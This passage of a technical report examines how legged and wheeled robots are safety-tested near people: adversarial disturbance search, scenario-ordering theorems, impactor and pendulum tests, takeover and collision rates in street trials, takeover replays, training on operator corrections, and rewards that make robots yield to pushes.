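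The second target was a much more robust policy from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot contest in tunnels and caves. No single type of disturbance within the limits made it fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues applied only false orientation readings and changes to the speed command, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the policy lost its balance both in simulation and on flat ground in the laboratory, where they stopped each run early to protect the hardware. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it kept its balance in both. The robot's ordinary orientation estimate had peak errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the errors in the attack were realistic in size, although such a harmful sequence of them would be rare.

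Human testers were much worse at finding weaknesses. The team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. Their successful attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to similar information and a similar response speed. A developer who tests a robot by pushing it and finds no problem therefore has little evidence that it is robust, though the volunteers might have done better with more time.

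### What retraining on the failures gains

Shi and colleagues then continued training the robust policy in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that a robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting policy, and these could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on all four terrains tested. The physical robot also kept its footing better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress.

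This evidence depended on training new adversaries. When the team retrained the simple policy against an adversary that could push towards only one side, a second adversary made it fall by pushing towards the other. The retrained policy would have looked safe if it had faced only the old attacks. The search is not guaranteed to find every weakness, since each adversary tends to settle on one method of attack.

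Later work applies the same approach to more robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made simulated ANYmal and Aliengo quadrupeds lose their balance within about two seconds, using disturbances that followed the rhythm of their steps. *Keep on Going* (2025), which studies humanoids, penalises the adversary for every step on which it attacks, to concentrate its attacks on a few critical moments. This is meant to keep the retrained policy from being cautious all the time. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a biped trained without an adversary succeeded in only 12 per cent of runs when its speed commands varied most erratically, and adversarial training raised that rate considerably. A navigation layer might send such erratic commands in a crowd.

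### Whether riskier scenarios make testing more efficient

It seems obvious that a tester should start with the most dangerous scenarios. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots*, dispute this with a "no free lunch" theorem, adapted from a classic result about search algorithms. Suppose that two test methods, A and B, choose from the same scenarios and differ only in the order or the probabilities with which they choose them. For any particular sequence g of m test results, the theorem states that

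Σ P(g | f, m, A) = Σ P(g | f, m, B),

where both sums run over every conceivable robot f. Averaged over all of them, neither method finds failures sooner.

For example, suppose the only scenarios are a hard push and a gentle push, and a robot either survives each one or falls. There are four possible robots: one survives both pushes, one falls only to the hard push, one falls only to the gentle push, and one falls to both. Whichever push a tester tries first, two of the four robots fall on the first run.

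Weng and colleagues found a state in which a simulated Cassie robot with a learned controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell when pushed with 10 newtons. They also found that this controller was weakest against pushes from the rear left, while a second controller for the same robot was weak against pushes from a different direction. A list of hard scenarios compiled from one robot's failures may therefore be easy for another robot.

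The theorem depends on giving every conceivable robot equal weight, including physically impossible ones. Weng and colleagues accept that it no longer applies once the tester knows something about the robot. Testers always know something. For example, no legged robot can stop within a metre from 10 m/s, so a person who appears a metre ahead of a fast robot is a harder test than one who appears 50 metres ahead. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between methods that apply different disturbances or react differently to the robot's state. The adversary of Shi and colleagues differs in this way, so its success after 1,000 unsuccessful trials doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem is still a useful warning that a tester's idea of what is risky is an assumption about the robot and may be wrong.

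Efficiency also depends on the purpose of the test. An adversary that makes a robot fall in every run proves that a weakness exists, but its 100 per cent success rate does not measure how often the robot would fall in ordinary use. Random sampling estimates that frequency but may never reveal the weakness. A developer looking for faults to repair needs adversarial search, while an insurer, or a city deciding whether to admit the robot, also needs to know how often it would fall.

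A technique called importance sampling tries to provide both. The tester runs risky scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then gives each failure less weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

F(x_i) is 1 if the robot fails in scenario x_i and 0 otherwise, p is how often the scenario occurs in reality, and q is how often it occurs in the test. If a child steps out in one real encounter in 1,000 but in half of the test runs, each such collision counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) developed the technique for cars using real driving data. There is no comparable record of how people behave around legged robots, so p would be a guess, and any error in it would directly affect the estimated failure rate.

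Even with good data, the method can be unreliable. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran one such test repeatedly on the same self-driving software, using its designers' own code. Pairs of runs gave clearly different risk estimates and needed very different numbers of samples.

### Hitting a real robot with a measured blow

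Most of these results come from simulation. Researchers have usually tested real robots with kicks, hockey sticks and yoga balls, whose impacts nobody can repeat exactly. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, instead borrowed a device from car-safety research. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram along a straight line, at a speed the operator can set to within 0.1 m/s. They struck a Digit humanoid on the front of its torso 36 times while it walked on the spot under three different controllers.

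They describe each blow by its momentum (mass times speed) rather than its force. Force depends on how long the contact lasts, and a robot that gives way lengthens the contact and lowers the force. If blows were described by force, two robots struck by the same ram at the same speed would appear to have faced different tests when one gave way more than the other.

The best controller overall withstood a blow of 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as the average effective momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch. Harder blows did not always have worse results. Under the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell when the ram struck at 3.89 m/s but recovered from a blow at 4.23 m/s. Under another controller, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The robot was at a different point in its stride at each impact, which may explain some of this variation. Surviving one blow is therefore weak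 evidence that the robot would survive the next.

The 36 impacts are not enough to estimate a failure rate, because few happened at any one speed. The team raised the air pressure step by step and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. Ruling out a 1 per cent chance of falling at even one speed would take 299 impacts without a fall, which is a lot for an expensive machine.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators to learn more from a small number of real trials. For every possible value μ of the true average result, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. After each real result y, between 0 and 1, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If μ is the true average, the money has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units.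 The tester therefore discards every μ for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the confidence interval.

The simulators only help to choose λ, so a poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval is still valid. The tester may stop at any time. In tests that included a Unitree Go2 struck by a pendulum and a G1 following joystick commands, the method's intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those from existing methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

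However, the method doesn't reduce the number of real runs needed when failures are rare. Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean run. λ can't go below −1/(1 − μ), since one failure could then put the gambler in debt. A clean run can therefore multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − μ), and n clean runs by at most (1 − μ)⁻ⁿ. This reaches 20 only when n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − μ), which is the same formula as for random sampling. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent therefore still takes 299 clean real runs, even with a perfect simulator. The method is more useful for quantities that vary from run to run, such as how far a robot moves after a shove, which matters to anyone standing beside it. Chen and Weng measured this distance for the Go2.

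The pendulum test followed a draft from *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), a project at the standards body ASTM International with Weng as its technical contact. In the announcement, Weng described the goal as measuring whether a robot can walk "without falling-over", and the primary objective as making robots safe enough to interact with people. Staying upright is only part of that safety, since the H1 that knocked a man down in Beijing did not fall.

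### Counting contact with people as a failure

In principle, sampling and search work with any definition of failure. Weng and colleagues say their method could extend to navigation and collision avoidance, but they tested only walking. To look for collisions, a tester would have to run the complete robot, including its sensors and navigation layer.

Contact with a person would then count as a failure alongside falling. The two need separate totals, because a change that reduces one may increase the other. For example, a robot that brakes harder for pedestrians may fall more often. It also matters who moved into whom, since a robot that stands still while a distracted walker bumps into it has not failed in the same way as one that moves into someone. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) reports active and passive collisions with people separately, at seven speed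 limits from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s.

The state would have to include the person as well as the robot. Six quantities might be enough for one pedestrian: the robot's speed, and the person's distance, direction, speed, heading and time in view. With ten values for each, the grid has a million points. The number of clean runs in the formula stays the same, because it depends only on ε and β, but 299 runs would cover less than one grid point in 3,000 and could easily miss a small dangerous region.

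It therefore makes sense to concentrate tests where the outcome is in doubt. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for robot arms, sampling in two stages to locate the boundary at which the arm succeeds half the time. A robot running at 3 m/s, with a 0.2-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², should need about 1.7 metres to stop, so the boundary should lie where a person appears at that distance. If a tester placed people at random distances of up to 10 metres, only a tenth of the runs would fall within half a metre of that boundary, and in most of the others the robot would either have no chance of stopping in time or stop easily.

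To find collisions, an adversary would need to control the simulated person instead of pushing the robot, and it would need a different reward. When Shi and colleagues rewarded their adversary only for lowering the walking policy's reward, it made the robot follow commands badly but did not make it fall. Rewarding falls would likewise not train the adversary to find collisions. It should be rewarded for contact between the robot and the person, and rewarded more for contact at high speed.

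An adversarial search would need limits on how the simulated person can move. Without them, the adversary would quickly learn to make people leap in front of the robot at the last moment, which would reveal nothing about the controller. Weng and colleagues faced the same problem with cars and did not let the test vehicle cut in when the gap was 2 metres or less. For a pedestrian, the tester could cap speed and acceleration at human values and discard collisions that are unavoidable according to the stopping-distance formula. The caps must still allow for running children, who are a realistic hazard and hard to avoid.

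The search should also include sensor errors. Shi and colleagues did not alter camera or lidar data, partly because there are too many readings for their method to manipulate efficiently, but a robot depends on these sensors to detect people. Their robust policy failed only under combinations of disturbances, so a controller that can handle a pedestrian crossing from the side and a few missing lidar readings separately may still fail when both occur at once.

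Once adversarial search has found collisions and the developer has retrained the policy on them, random sampling can estimate how often the final version still hits people. The sampled scenarios must be new, because the policy has already learned from the ones the adversary found. Avoiding those collisions would show little more than that the retraining worked for those cases.

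## What human takeovers revealed in street and sidewalk trials

Tests in simulation depend on guesses about how pedestrians behave. A trial on a real pavement avoids this, since the robot meets people, kerbs and parked trucks as often as it normally would. But somebody has to walk beside the robot or watch through its camera, and stop it or take control when something looks wrong. These takeovers protect bystanders, and developers often publish how many occurred as a measure of how well the robot did. They also interrupt the test just when its outcome would have been most informative.

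### Six runs in Tsukuba

In December 2025, a team took a Unitree Go2-W through the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual trial of autonomous robots in a Japanese city. The Go2-W is a 22 kg quadruped with a wheel at the end of each leg. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a course of about 2.8 km from the city hall past a train station, through a park and back, on walkways open to pedestrians. The robot's locomotion policy was blind. A navigation layer above it used lidar and a prebuilt map to follow a fixed route. This layer slowed or stopped the robot for anything in the way, and planned a detour if the obstacle stayed too long.

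The robot completed all six runs, each lasting more than an hour, but the operator took over in two of them. In one, a misplaced road cone blocked the route near a road crossing, where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance so that the robot would not swerve into the road. The operator removed the cone. In the other, a truck was parked on the course, and passing it meant entering the oncoming lane at a blind spot. The robot could not detect and avoid fast-moving vehicles, so the operator pressed the emergency stop, waited for an oncoming vehicle to pass and let the robot continue.

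On the last day, the robot ran into another team's robot and their wheels became entangled. Its motors kept pushing until it came free, and it finished the course. The run record correctly lists "None" under interventions, but the collision is visible in the motor temperatures, which rose sharply about 30 minutes after the start. The locomotion policy had no input that distinguished another robot's wheel from a person's foot, so it might have pushed just as hard against a foot.

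The count of two therefore includes a robot that was merely stuck and leaves out the one reported collision. Testers should count contacts separately. Motor logs can help find them, but a brief brush against someone's leg would not heat a motor noticeably, so a trial also needs video or a second observer.

The operators also gave help that does not appear in the count. Under the rules, at crosswalks and intersections with signals, the robot had to stop by itself and the operator had to confirm that it was safe to go on. The six runs are good evidence that the robot can follow a long route among pedestrians, but they give almost no evidence about whether it can cross a road.

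### Takeovers per kilometre and the share of distance under human control

Developers use two main measures. If a robot covers a total distance D with N takeovers, and a human controls it for a distance D_h, then

takeovers per kilometre = N/D,

share under human control = D_h/D.

The Go2-W had 2 takeovers in 16.8 km, or 0.12 per kilometre. The operator never drove it, so the share of distance under human control was zero. This measure does not count takeovers in which the robot only stands still, so it can be zero even when the operator often presses the stop button.

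WayTrace is a navigation system that turns the walking directions of a web map into short commands, such as "cross the road to the left", and then into a path for the robot. In *WayTrace*, Patel, Frey and colleagues (2026) tested it in Zurich on a Unitree B2W, another quadruped with wheels on its legs, at about 1.1 m/s. The operator never took over on three city-centre routes of 248 to 426 metres, but did so twice on a fourth, which ran 1.37 km along trails and through a university campus. Both times, the model that chooses the commands kept issuing a command for a turn the robot had already made, and the operator replaced it with "continue straight along the path". The robot covered 97.2 per cent of that route, all but about 38 metres, without intervention.

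One of the three routes without a takeover shows how much the count depends on the definition of a takeover. At a tram crossing on this Zurich route, the operator paused the robot to check for a tram, because WayTrace cannot react to trams. Patel and colleagues did not count this as an intervention, since neither the command nor the path changed. In Tsukuba, pausing the robot for an oncoming vehicle did count. The Zurich route has an autonomy score of 100 per cent, even though the robot also received a command to cross too early, stepped onto the road beside the crosswalk and joined the crosswalk partway over.

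SICNav, a planner that predicts how people will respond to the robot's movements, had far more takeovers. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in Munich on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot weighing 20 kg. Operators took over 27 times in 2.02 km on sidewalks (once every 82 seconds), 20 times in 3.75 km on the main campus, and twice in 0.96 km indoors.

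MIMIC learned to steer from recordings of human operators driving delivery robots by remote control. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wheeled delivery robot against CityWalker, an earlier navigation model, and a version of CityWalker retrained on the same recordings. On a 400-metre route, humans had to take over 4 times with MIMIC, 11 times with the retrained CityWalker and 19 times with the original.

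The table gives each rate with its 95 per cent confidence interval. The figures for the 400-metre route are based on the assumption that each controller drove it once.

| Trial | Robot | Distance | Takeovers | Per km | 95% range per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2-W, six runs | Wheels on legs | 16.8 km | 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| WayTrace, longest route | Wheels on legs | 1.37 km | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 5.3 |
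| WayTrace, all four routes | Wheels on legs | 2.35 km | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| SICNav, indoors | Wheels | 0.96 km | 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 7.5 |
| SICNav, campus | Wheels | 3.75 km | 20 | 5.3 | 3.3 to 8.2 |
| SICNav, sidewalks | Wheels | 2.02 km | 27 | 13 | 9 to 19 |
| MIMIC | Wheels | 0.4 km | 4 | 10 | 3 to 26 |
| CityWalker, retrained | Wheels | 0.4 km | 11 | 28 | 14 to 49 |
| CityWalker, original | Wheels | 0.4 km | 19 | 48 | 29 to 74 |

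The ranges assume that takeovers happen independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If m is the expected number on a route, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2).

The chance of seeing two or fewer takeovers falls to 2.5 per cent when the expected number, m, is 7.22, which is the upper limit for two observed takeovers. The lower limit is 0.24, where the chance of seeing two or more is 2.5 per cent. Dividing both limits by 1.37 km gives a true rate on WayTrace's longest route of between 0.2 and 5.3 takeovers per kilometre, an almost 30-fold range. Real takeovers also cluster. Both of those in Zurich had the same cause, and a route with more open plazas might have had several more. By the same logic as the sample-size formula for clean runs, showing that a robot has fewer than 0.1 collisions per kilometre takes about 30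 km without a collision.

FlowPilot, from the same laboratory as MIMIC, steers with a single camera and learns from takeovers. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km, mostly with a wheeled robot but also with a legged Unitree Go2. The operator controlled 14.6 per cent of the distance with CityWalker, 2.0 per cent with FlowPilot before it learned from takeovers, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. The takeover rate fell by 52.1 per cent, from 0.073 to 0.035.

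The paper gives no unit for these rates. They cannot be per kilometre, because 0.035 per kilometre over 2.8 km would be about a tenth of a takeover. If they are per 100 metres, FlowPilot went from about two takeovers to about one, which could easily be chance. If they are per 10 metres, it went from about 20 to about 10, which is better evidence of an improvement. The comparison with older models is stronger in either case, since CityWalker's rate was 0.483. The version trained on takeovers also did better in a later evaluation over 17.8 km at dusk and at night. He, Liu and colleagues left the older models out of that evaluation for safety, because several had behaved unstably on long routes. This was the responsible choice, but the controllers most likely to hit someone have therefore been tested the least.

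### Whether the fault lay in navigation or locomotion

Whenever the developers identified a cause, it was a navigation fault. The Go2-W had no way to handle the cone or the truck, and WayTrace misjudged when a turn was over. Samavi and colleagues believe that SICNav had more takeovers on sidewalks because it could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. They did not publish a count of takeovers by cause.

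That fault would have a different effect on a legged robot. In tests, the Go2-W went up and down a single 24 cm step, which is higher than most kerbs. A legged robot with SICNav's blind spot would probably step off the pavement without tipping over, and the operator would have to stop it from walking into the road rather than from falling.

The trials revealed one fault in locomotion that a test of a few minutes would have missed. When Matsuzawa and colleagues drove the Go2-W around the course by remote control in October, using the manufacturer's walking controller, it overheated and shut down after 36 minutes on one day and 26 on the next. Because the wheels stayed on the ground, the legs gradually spread, and the hip motors had to work harder to hold them. The team trained a new policy that lifts the robot's feet about twice a second, which let the legs return to their normal position.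 In December the motors reached no more than 68 °C, well below the roughly 85 °C at which the robot stops, though the weather was also much colder.

The lack of other locomotion faults is weak evidence that the walking policies were safe near people. None of these robots moved faster than about 1.5 m/s, and a robot at that speed can stop within a pace, so it hardly matters how well the policy brakes. The trials also didn't include any humanoids or running robots.

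Takeovers per kilometre are also a poor measure of how well a robot copes with people. Samavi and colleagues detected an average of 3.1 people at a time on the main campus and 2.7 on the sidewalks, yet the sidewalks had two and a half times as many takeovers per kilometre. Kerbs probably affected the rate more than crowds did. A robot could also have a very low rate because its route was empty.

He, Ma and colleagues dealt with this by having a pedestrian walk across the robot's path twice on every route, including three shorter ones. MIMIC avoided the pedestrian in 76 per cent of cases, the retrained CityWalker in 29 per cent and the original in 18 per cent. These rates are much more useful to a bystander than the takeover count because they measure failures per encounter. MIMIC, the best controller, also looks less impressive by this measure, since it failed to avoid the pedestrian in about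 one of every four crossings.

Recording the reason for each takeover would also help. *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), an earlier trial with a legged robot, set out in advance when supervisors should take over, such as when the robot walked too close to people or left the sidewalk without recovering. Supervisors sometimes stepped in front of the robot to act as pedestrians, and over 3.2 km it avoided 17 of 19 obstacles.

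### Why takeovers hide collisions

Operators have to take over before they can know whether the robot will hit someone. In trials by He, Liu and colleagues, operators took over when the robot came too close to an obstacle or a pedestrian, which the researchers acknowledge makes collision rates "less informative".

Some of these takeovers are bound to be unnecessary, because people react more slowly than robots. Suppose a robot approaches a standing pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, FlowPilot's speed limit, and can brake at 4 m/s². A robot with a 0.2-second delay can start reacting at a gap of 0.6 metres and still stop in time, but an operator who takes 0.8 seconds to react has to decide at 1.5 metres. Over the 0.9 metres between those points, the operator cannot tell whether the robot is going to brake, so a careful operator has to stop it either way. At 3 m/s this distance doubles to 1.8 metres, so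 takeover counts become less informative as robots get faster.

Operators also differ in when they take over. One who steps in at 3 metres will record more takeovers than one who steps in at 1.5 metres, even with the same robot on the same street. Operators may relax after an hour without trouble. They may also react sooner to a controller they distrust, so in a fair comparison they should not know which controller is running. An operator also has to be ready, which may not have been true in Beijing, where one person was reportedly handing the remote control to another when the H1 ran into a man.

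The collision rate without an operator would be

collision rate = (C + q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)/D,

where C is the number of collisions that actually happened and q_i is the probability that the robot would have hit something if the operator had not made takeover i. Ten takeovers with q = 0.1 add one expected collision, and so does a single takeover with q = 1. A developer who publishes only N has left out the information needed to tell these cases apart.

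Simulations by He, Liu and colleagues show how far takeover and collision rates can diverge. Nobody stepped in until the robot had failed, so the team could count both over 36 km of routes. The table shows the paper's normalised rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Takeovers | Collisions | Left the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.212 | 0.043 | 0.169 |
| MBRA | 0.103 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
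| S2E | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| FlowPilot | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

MBRA needed half as many takeovers as ViNT but collided just as often. FlowPilot needed fewer takeovers than S2E but collided slightly more often. Most of the reduction in takeovers came from staying on the sidewalk, which is useful but does not protect the people walking there.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, recommends judging a takeover by the motion that follows it. The driver's first input shows only that an intervention has begun. The study suggests recording how hard the car then had to brake and the lowest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a sidewalk robot, the smallest gap after the takeover would help distinguish a narrow escape from a routine precaution.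 A low time to collision does not prove that a crash was coming, because the calculation assumes that neither side changes speed.

### Replaying the moments before a takeover

A developer can estimate q by recreating the scene in simulation and letting the robot continue without the operator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published the best-documented use of this method for cars. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

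1. Start the simulated car with the position, velocity and acceleration it had just before the takeover, running the same software version on the recorded sensor data.
2. Check whether its simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that person's recorded movement with a model of how a human would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

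The third step is necessary because other people responded to what the operator did. For example, a recording may show a pedestrian walking on in front of a robot that the operator had stopped. Without the takeover, the pedestrian might have seen the robot coming and waited.

When Waymo simulated what would have happened without each human takeover, the car touched nothing in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that really happened over 6.1 million miles, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. In sidewalk robot trials too, raw takeover counts can greatly exaggerate the danger and raw collision counts can greatly understate it. The proportions would probably be different, since Waymo counted every disengagement, for any reason, and its cars were far more mature than a research robot.

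The result of replaying a robot takeover in simulation depends heavily on the model of the other person. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tested a crash-risk measure by copying a simulated traffic scene and making the leading car brake in the copy. In a pilot with the standard model of the following driver, no cars touched, because that driver always kept a very large gap. The study therefore varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and reported the smallest gap as well as the contacts. Replays of takeovers have the same weakness if the simulated pedestrian always jumps aside.

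A tester could replay each takeover twice, first with a pedestrian who ignores the robot and then with one who reacts as quickly as an attentive adult. Suppose a robot has 20 takeovers and no collisions in 10 km. If it hits the inattentive pedestrian in six replays and the attentive one in two, the estimated collision rate is between 0.2 and 0.6 per kilometre. This range is more useful than a takeover rate of 2 per kilometre, and it shows how much the robot relies on people getting out of its way.

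Legged robots make the replay harder. It has to include the walking policy, since a robot in mid-stride may need another step before it can slow down, and the sim-to-real gap affects how accurately the simulator reproduces this. The recorded camera images also show only what the robot saw on its actual path, so the tester has to generate new ones as soon as the simulated robot leaves that path. Replays are therefore most reliable for the first second or two, which at walking speed covers most of the collisions that an operator would have prevented.

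Replays can also show whether a better controller could have avoided the collision. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) rewinds a simulated failure by the vehicle's minimum reaction time and reruns it with a modified controller. If the modified controller also collides, the robot probably made its mistake earlier, perhaps by approaching a blind corner too fast.

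### Turning takeovers into training data

Each takeover marks a situation that the robot handled badly, or at least one that worried the operator. Developers have therefore used takeovers to train robots as well as to score them. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a robot drive on sidewalks while a person disengaged its autonomy whenever it did something undesirable. A network learned to predict from the current sensor data which actions would lead to a disengagement, and the robot chose actions to avoid one. It did better than robots trained by imitation or by other reinforcement learning methods.

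This approach needs no hand-written reward for safety, but the robot learns the operator's mistakes as well as their judgement. If the operator lets the robot pass within 20 cm of people, the network gets no signal that such passes are bad.

FlowPilot also learns from what the operator did instead. Each takeover produces a pair of paths from the same situation: the one the robot had planned and the one the operator chose. The robot scores 64 typical paths and turns the scores into probabilities. Training then reduces

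L = −log σ(β·(log p₊ − log p₋)),

where p₊ is the probability of the typical path closest to the operator's choice, p₋ is that of the path closest to the robot's plan, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β = 1, this simplifies to ln(1 + p₋/p₊). If the robot gives its own plan a probability of 0.6 and the operator's path 0.2, the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If training reverses these probabilities, it falls to 0.29. Other terms keep the new policy close to the old one, because a small set of corrections (about 13,000 frames from real streets) could otherwise damage skills learned from 300 hours of driving.

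He, Liu and colleagues tested this training in simulation on three robots with different cameras and dynamics, over 300 short trials for each. A simulated expert replaced the operator. The last column is the remainder, which should be timeouts.

| Robot | Training on takeovers | Success | Collision | Left the sidewalk | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Before | 42% | 43% | 1% | 14% |
| R0 | After | 55% | 31% | 14% | 0% |
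| R1 | Before | 29% | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| R1 | After | 44% | 43% | 13% | 0% |
| R2 | Before | 24% | 21% | 1% | 54% |
| R2 | After | 35% | 49% | 16% | 0% |

After the training, the success rate rose for all three robots. The first two also collided less often, but the third robot's collision rate more than doubled. Before the training, that robot had often failed to finish in time. Afterwards it kept moving, and many of the former timeouts apparently became collisions.

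The rule for simulated takeovers may explain this. The expert stepped in when the robot came close to a collision or the edge of the sidewalk, and also when its planned path differed from a reference route by more than 1 metre on average. Suppose the reference route advances at 1 m/s and the robot plans to stand still for the next four seconds. The two then differ by 2 metres on average, so the expert takes over, and the training treats stopping as the wrong choice.

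The same thing could happen on a real street. He, Liu and colleagues describe typical failures in which FlowPilot stopped in a narrow passage near pedestrians, or at a crosswalk while a pedestrian remained there, until the operator had to help. If those takeovers enter the training data like any others, the robot learns to prefer moving on near a pedestrian over waiting. Developers should at least label each takeover as a response to danger or to a stuck robot, and recheck the collision rate after training on either kind.

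### Policies that depend on rescue

A robot that is rescued during training may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulation, with falls instead of collisions. Whenever the robot leaned or sank too far from its normal posture, a recovery policy took over and tried to bring it back upright. The recorded movements therefore came from two controllers, but ordinary reinforcement learning attributes them all to the policy being trained, so that policy gets credit when the recovery policy prevents a fall.

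Crediting the policy with the outcome of rescues made training worse than having no rescuer when the rescuer was unreliable. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, the recovery policy brought the robot back in only 70 to 91 per cent of attempts. Two methods that gave this credit led to about 52,000 and 55,000 falls during training, compared with 38,000 without any rescue. The robot kept returning to the states in which it needed help.

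SafeExplorer corrects the credit by updating the policy only from the steps on which it was in control:

gradient = average of r(τ) · Σ 1[s_t is safe] · ∇log π(a_t | s_t).

Here r(τ) is the total reward of a run, and the bracket is 1 when the policy was acting and 0 when the rescuer was. Rescues still affect the total reward, so the policy can learn that needing one lowers that reward. A separate term trains the policy to copy the rescuer's actions, but only from successful rescues. On Ant, this reduced the number of falls during training to 866. Variants that did not select successful rescues rarely learned the task.

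The same precaution would make sense for human takeovers. An operator may swerve the wrong way or brake too late, and FlowPilot's training treats the operator's path as the better one without checking how it turned out. The motion after the takeover, or a replay of both paths, could show whether the correction helped.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the trained policies with the rescuer switched off. On Ant, the SafeExplorer policy fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for a policy trained without a rescuer. On a simulated Unitree Go1, it performed worse without the rescuer than with it, and the rescuer was still acting about 5 per cent of the time at the end of training. They regard the rescuer as a permanent part of the system. That is reasonable when the rescuer is software running on the robot, but a human operator may look away, lose the connection or supervise several robots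 at once. Before removing the operator or giving each one more robots to watch, a developer needs results without takeovers, either from replays or from a closed course with dummies in place of pedestrians.

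## Controllers that resist or yield when a person is touched

A robot that works near people for long enough will touch someone, whether or not an operator is watching. The locomotion policy largely determines how hard and how long the robot presses. Training with simulated shoves teaches the policy to absorb contact and keep moving, so the robot can fail to respond even to someone it is already touching.

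### How push training teaches resistance

Random pushes in training bias a policy towards resisting outside forces, according to Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, because the reward favours stability under every push. Their velocity-tracking reward is

r_c = exp(−|v − v_c|²/σ),

where v is the robot's velocity, v_c is the commanded velocity, and σ is a constant. With σ at 0.25 and a command of 1 m/s, a robot that someone holds still earns almost nothing, just as a sprinting robot does when it slows without a command. If it leans in and pushes the person back at 0.8 m/s, it earns 85 per cent of the maximum. The term takes no account of the force on the person.

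The clearest evidence for this effect comes from *CompliantBot*, in which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three walking policies for a simulated Unitree G1. The first received the usual training, the second was also subjected to sustained pulls but kept the usual reward, and the third was subjected to the pulls and rewarded for giving way to them. They then pulled on the robot's wrist as it walked at 0.5 m/s.

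| Training | Wrist moved by a 5 N pull | Wrist moved by a 10 N pull | Mean force from a spring on the wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 13.8 cm | 27.1 cm | 13.5 N |
| Pulls, usual reward | 9.9 cm | 20.0 cm | 14.4 N |
| Pulls, reward for yielding | 17.6 cm | 39.4 cm | 10.3 N |

The robot became stiffer when it was pulled during training but not rewarded for yielding. A developer who adds stronger shoves to training, hoping to make a robot safer around people, may therefore make it harder for people to push away.

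### Rewarding a robot for giving way

Leng and colleagues add a second reward that treats a force as if it were a velocity command:

r_f = exp(−|v − k·F|²/σ),

where F is the outside force and k converts newtons into metres per second. If k is 0.02, a person pushing back with 20 N is in effect asking the robot to retreat at 0.4 m/s. The weights on the two rewards add up to 2, and an operator can change the balance while the robot runs. With all the weight on r_c, the robot earns most by walking on, and with all of it on r_f, it earns most by backing away. The robot has no force sensor, so a network infers the force from recent joint and body readings.

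A pull of about 10 N moved a real Booster T1 humanoid when its policy was weighted entirely toward compliance. With the ordinary policy, moving the robot took more than 25 N, and the force often exceeded the gauge's 30 N range.

CompliantBot does not convert forces into velocities. During training, a virtual spring pulls on a randomly chosen part of the body, and the robot can reduce the pull by moving towards the spring's fixed end. The reward while the spring acts is

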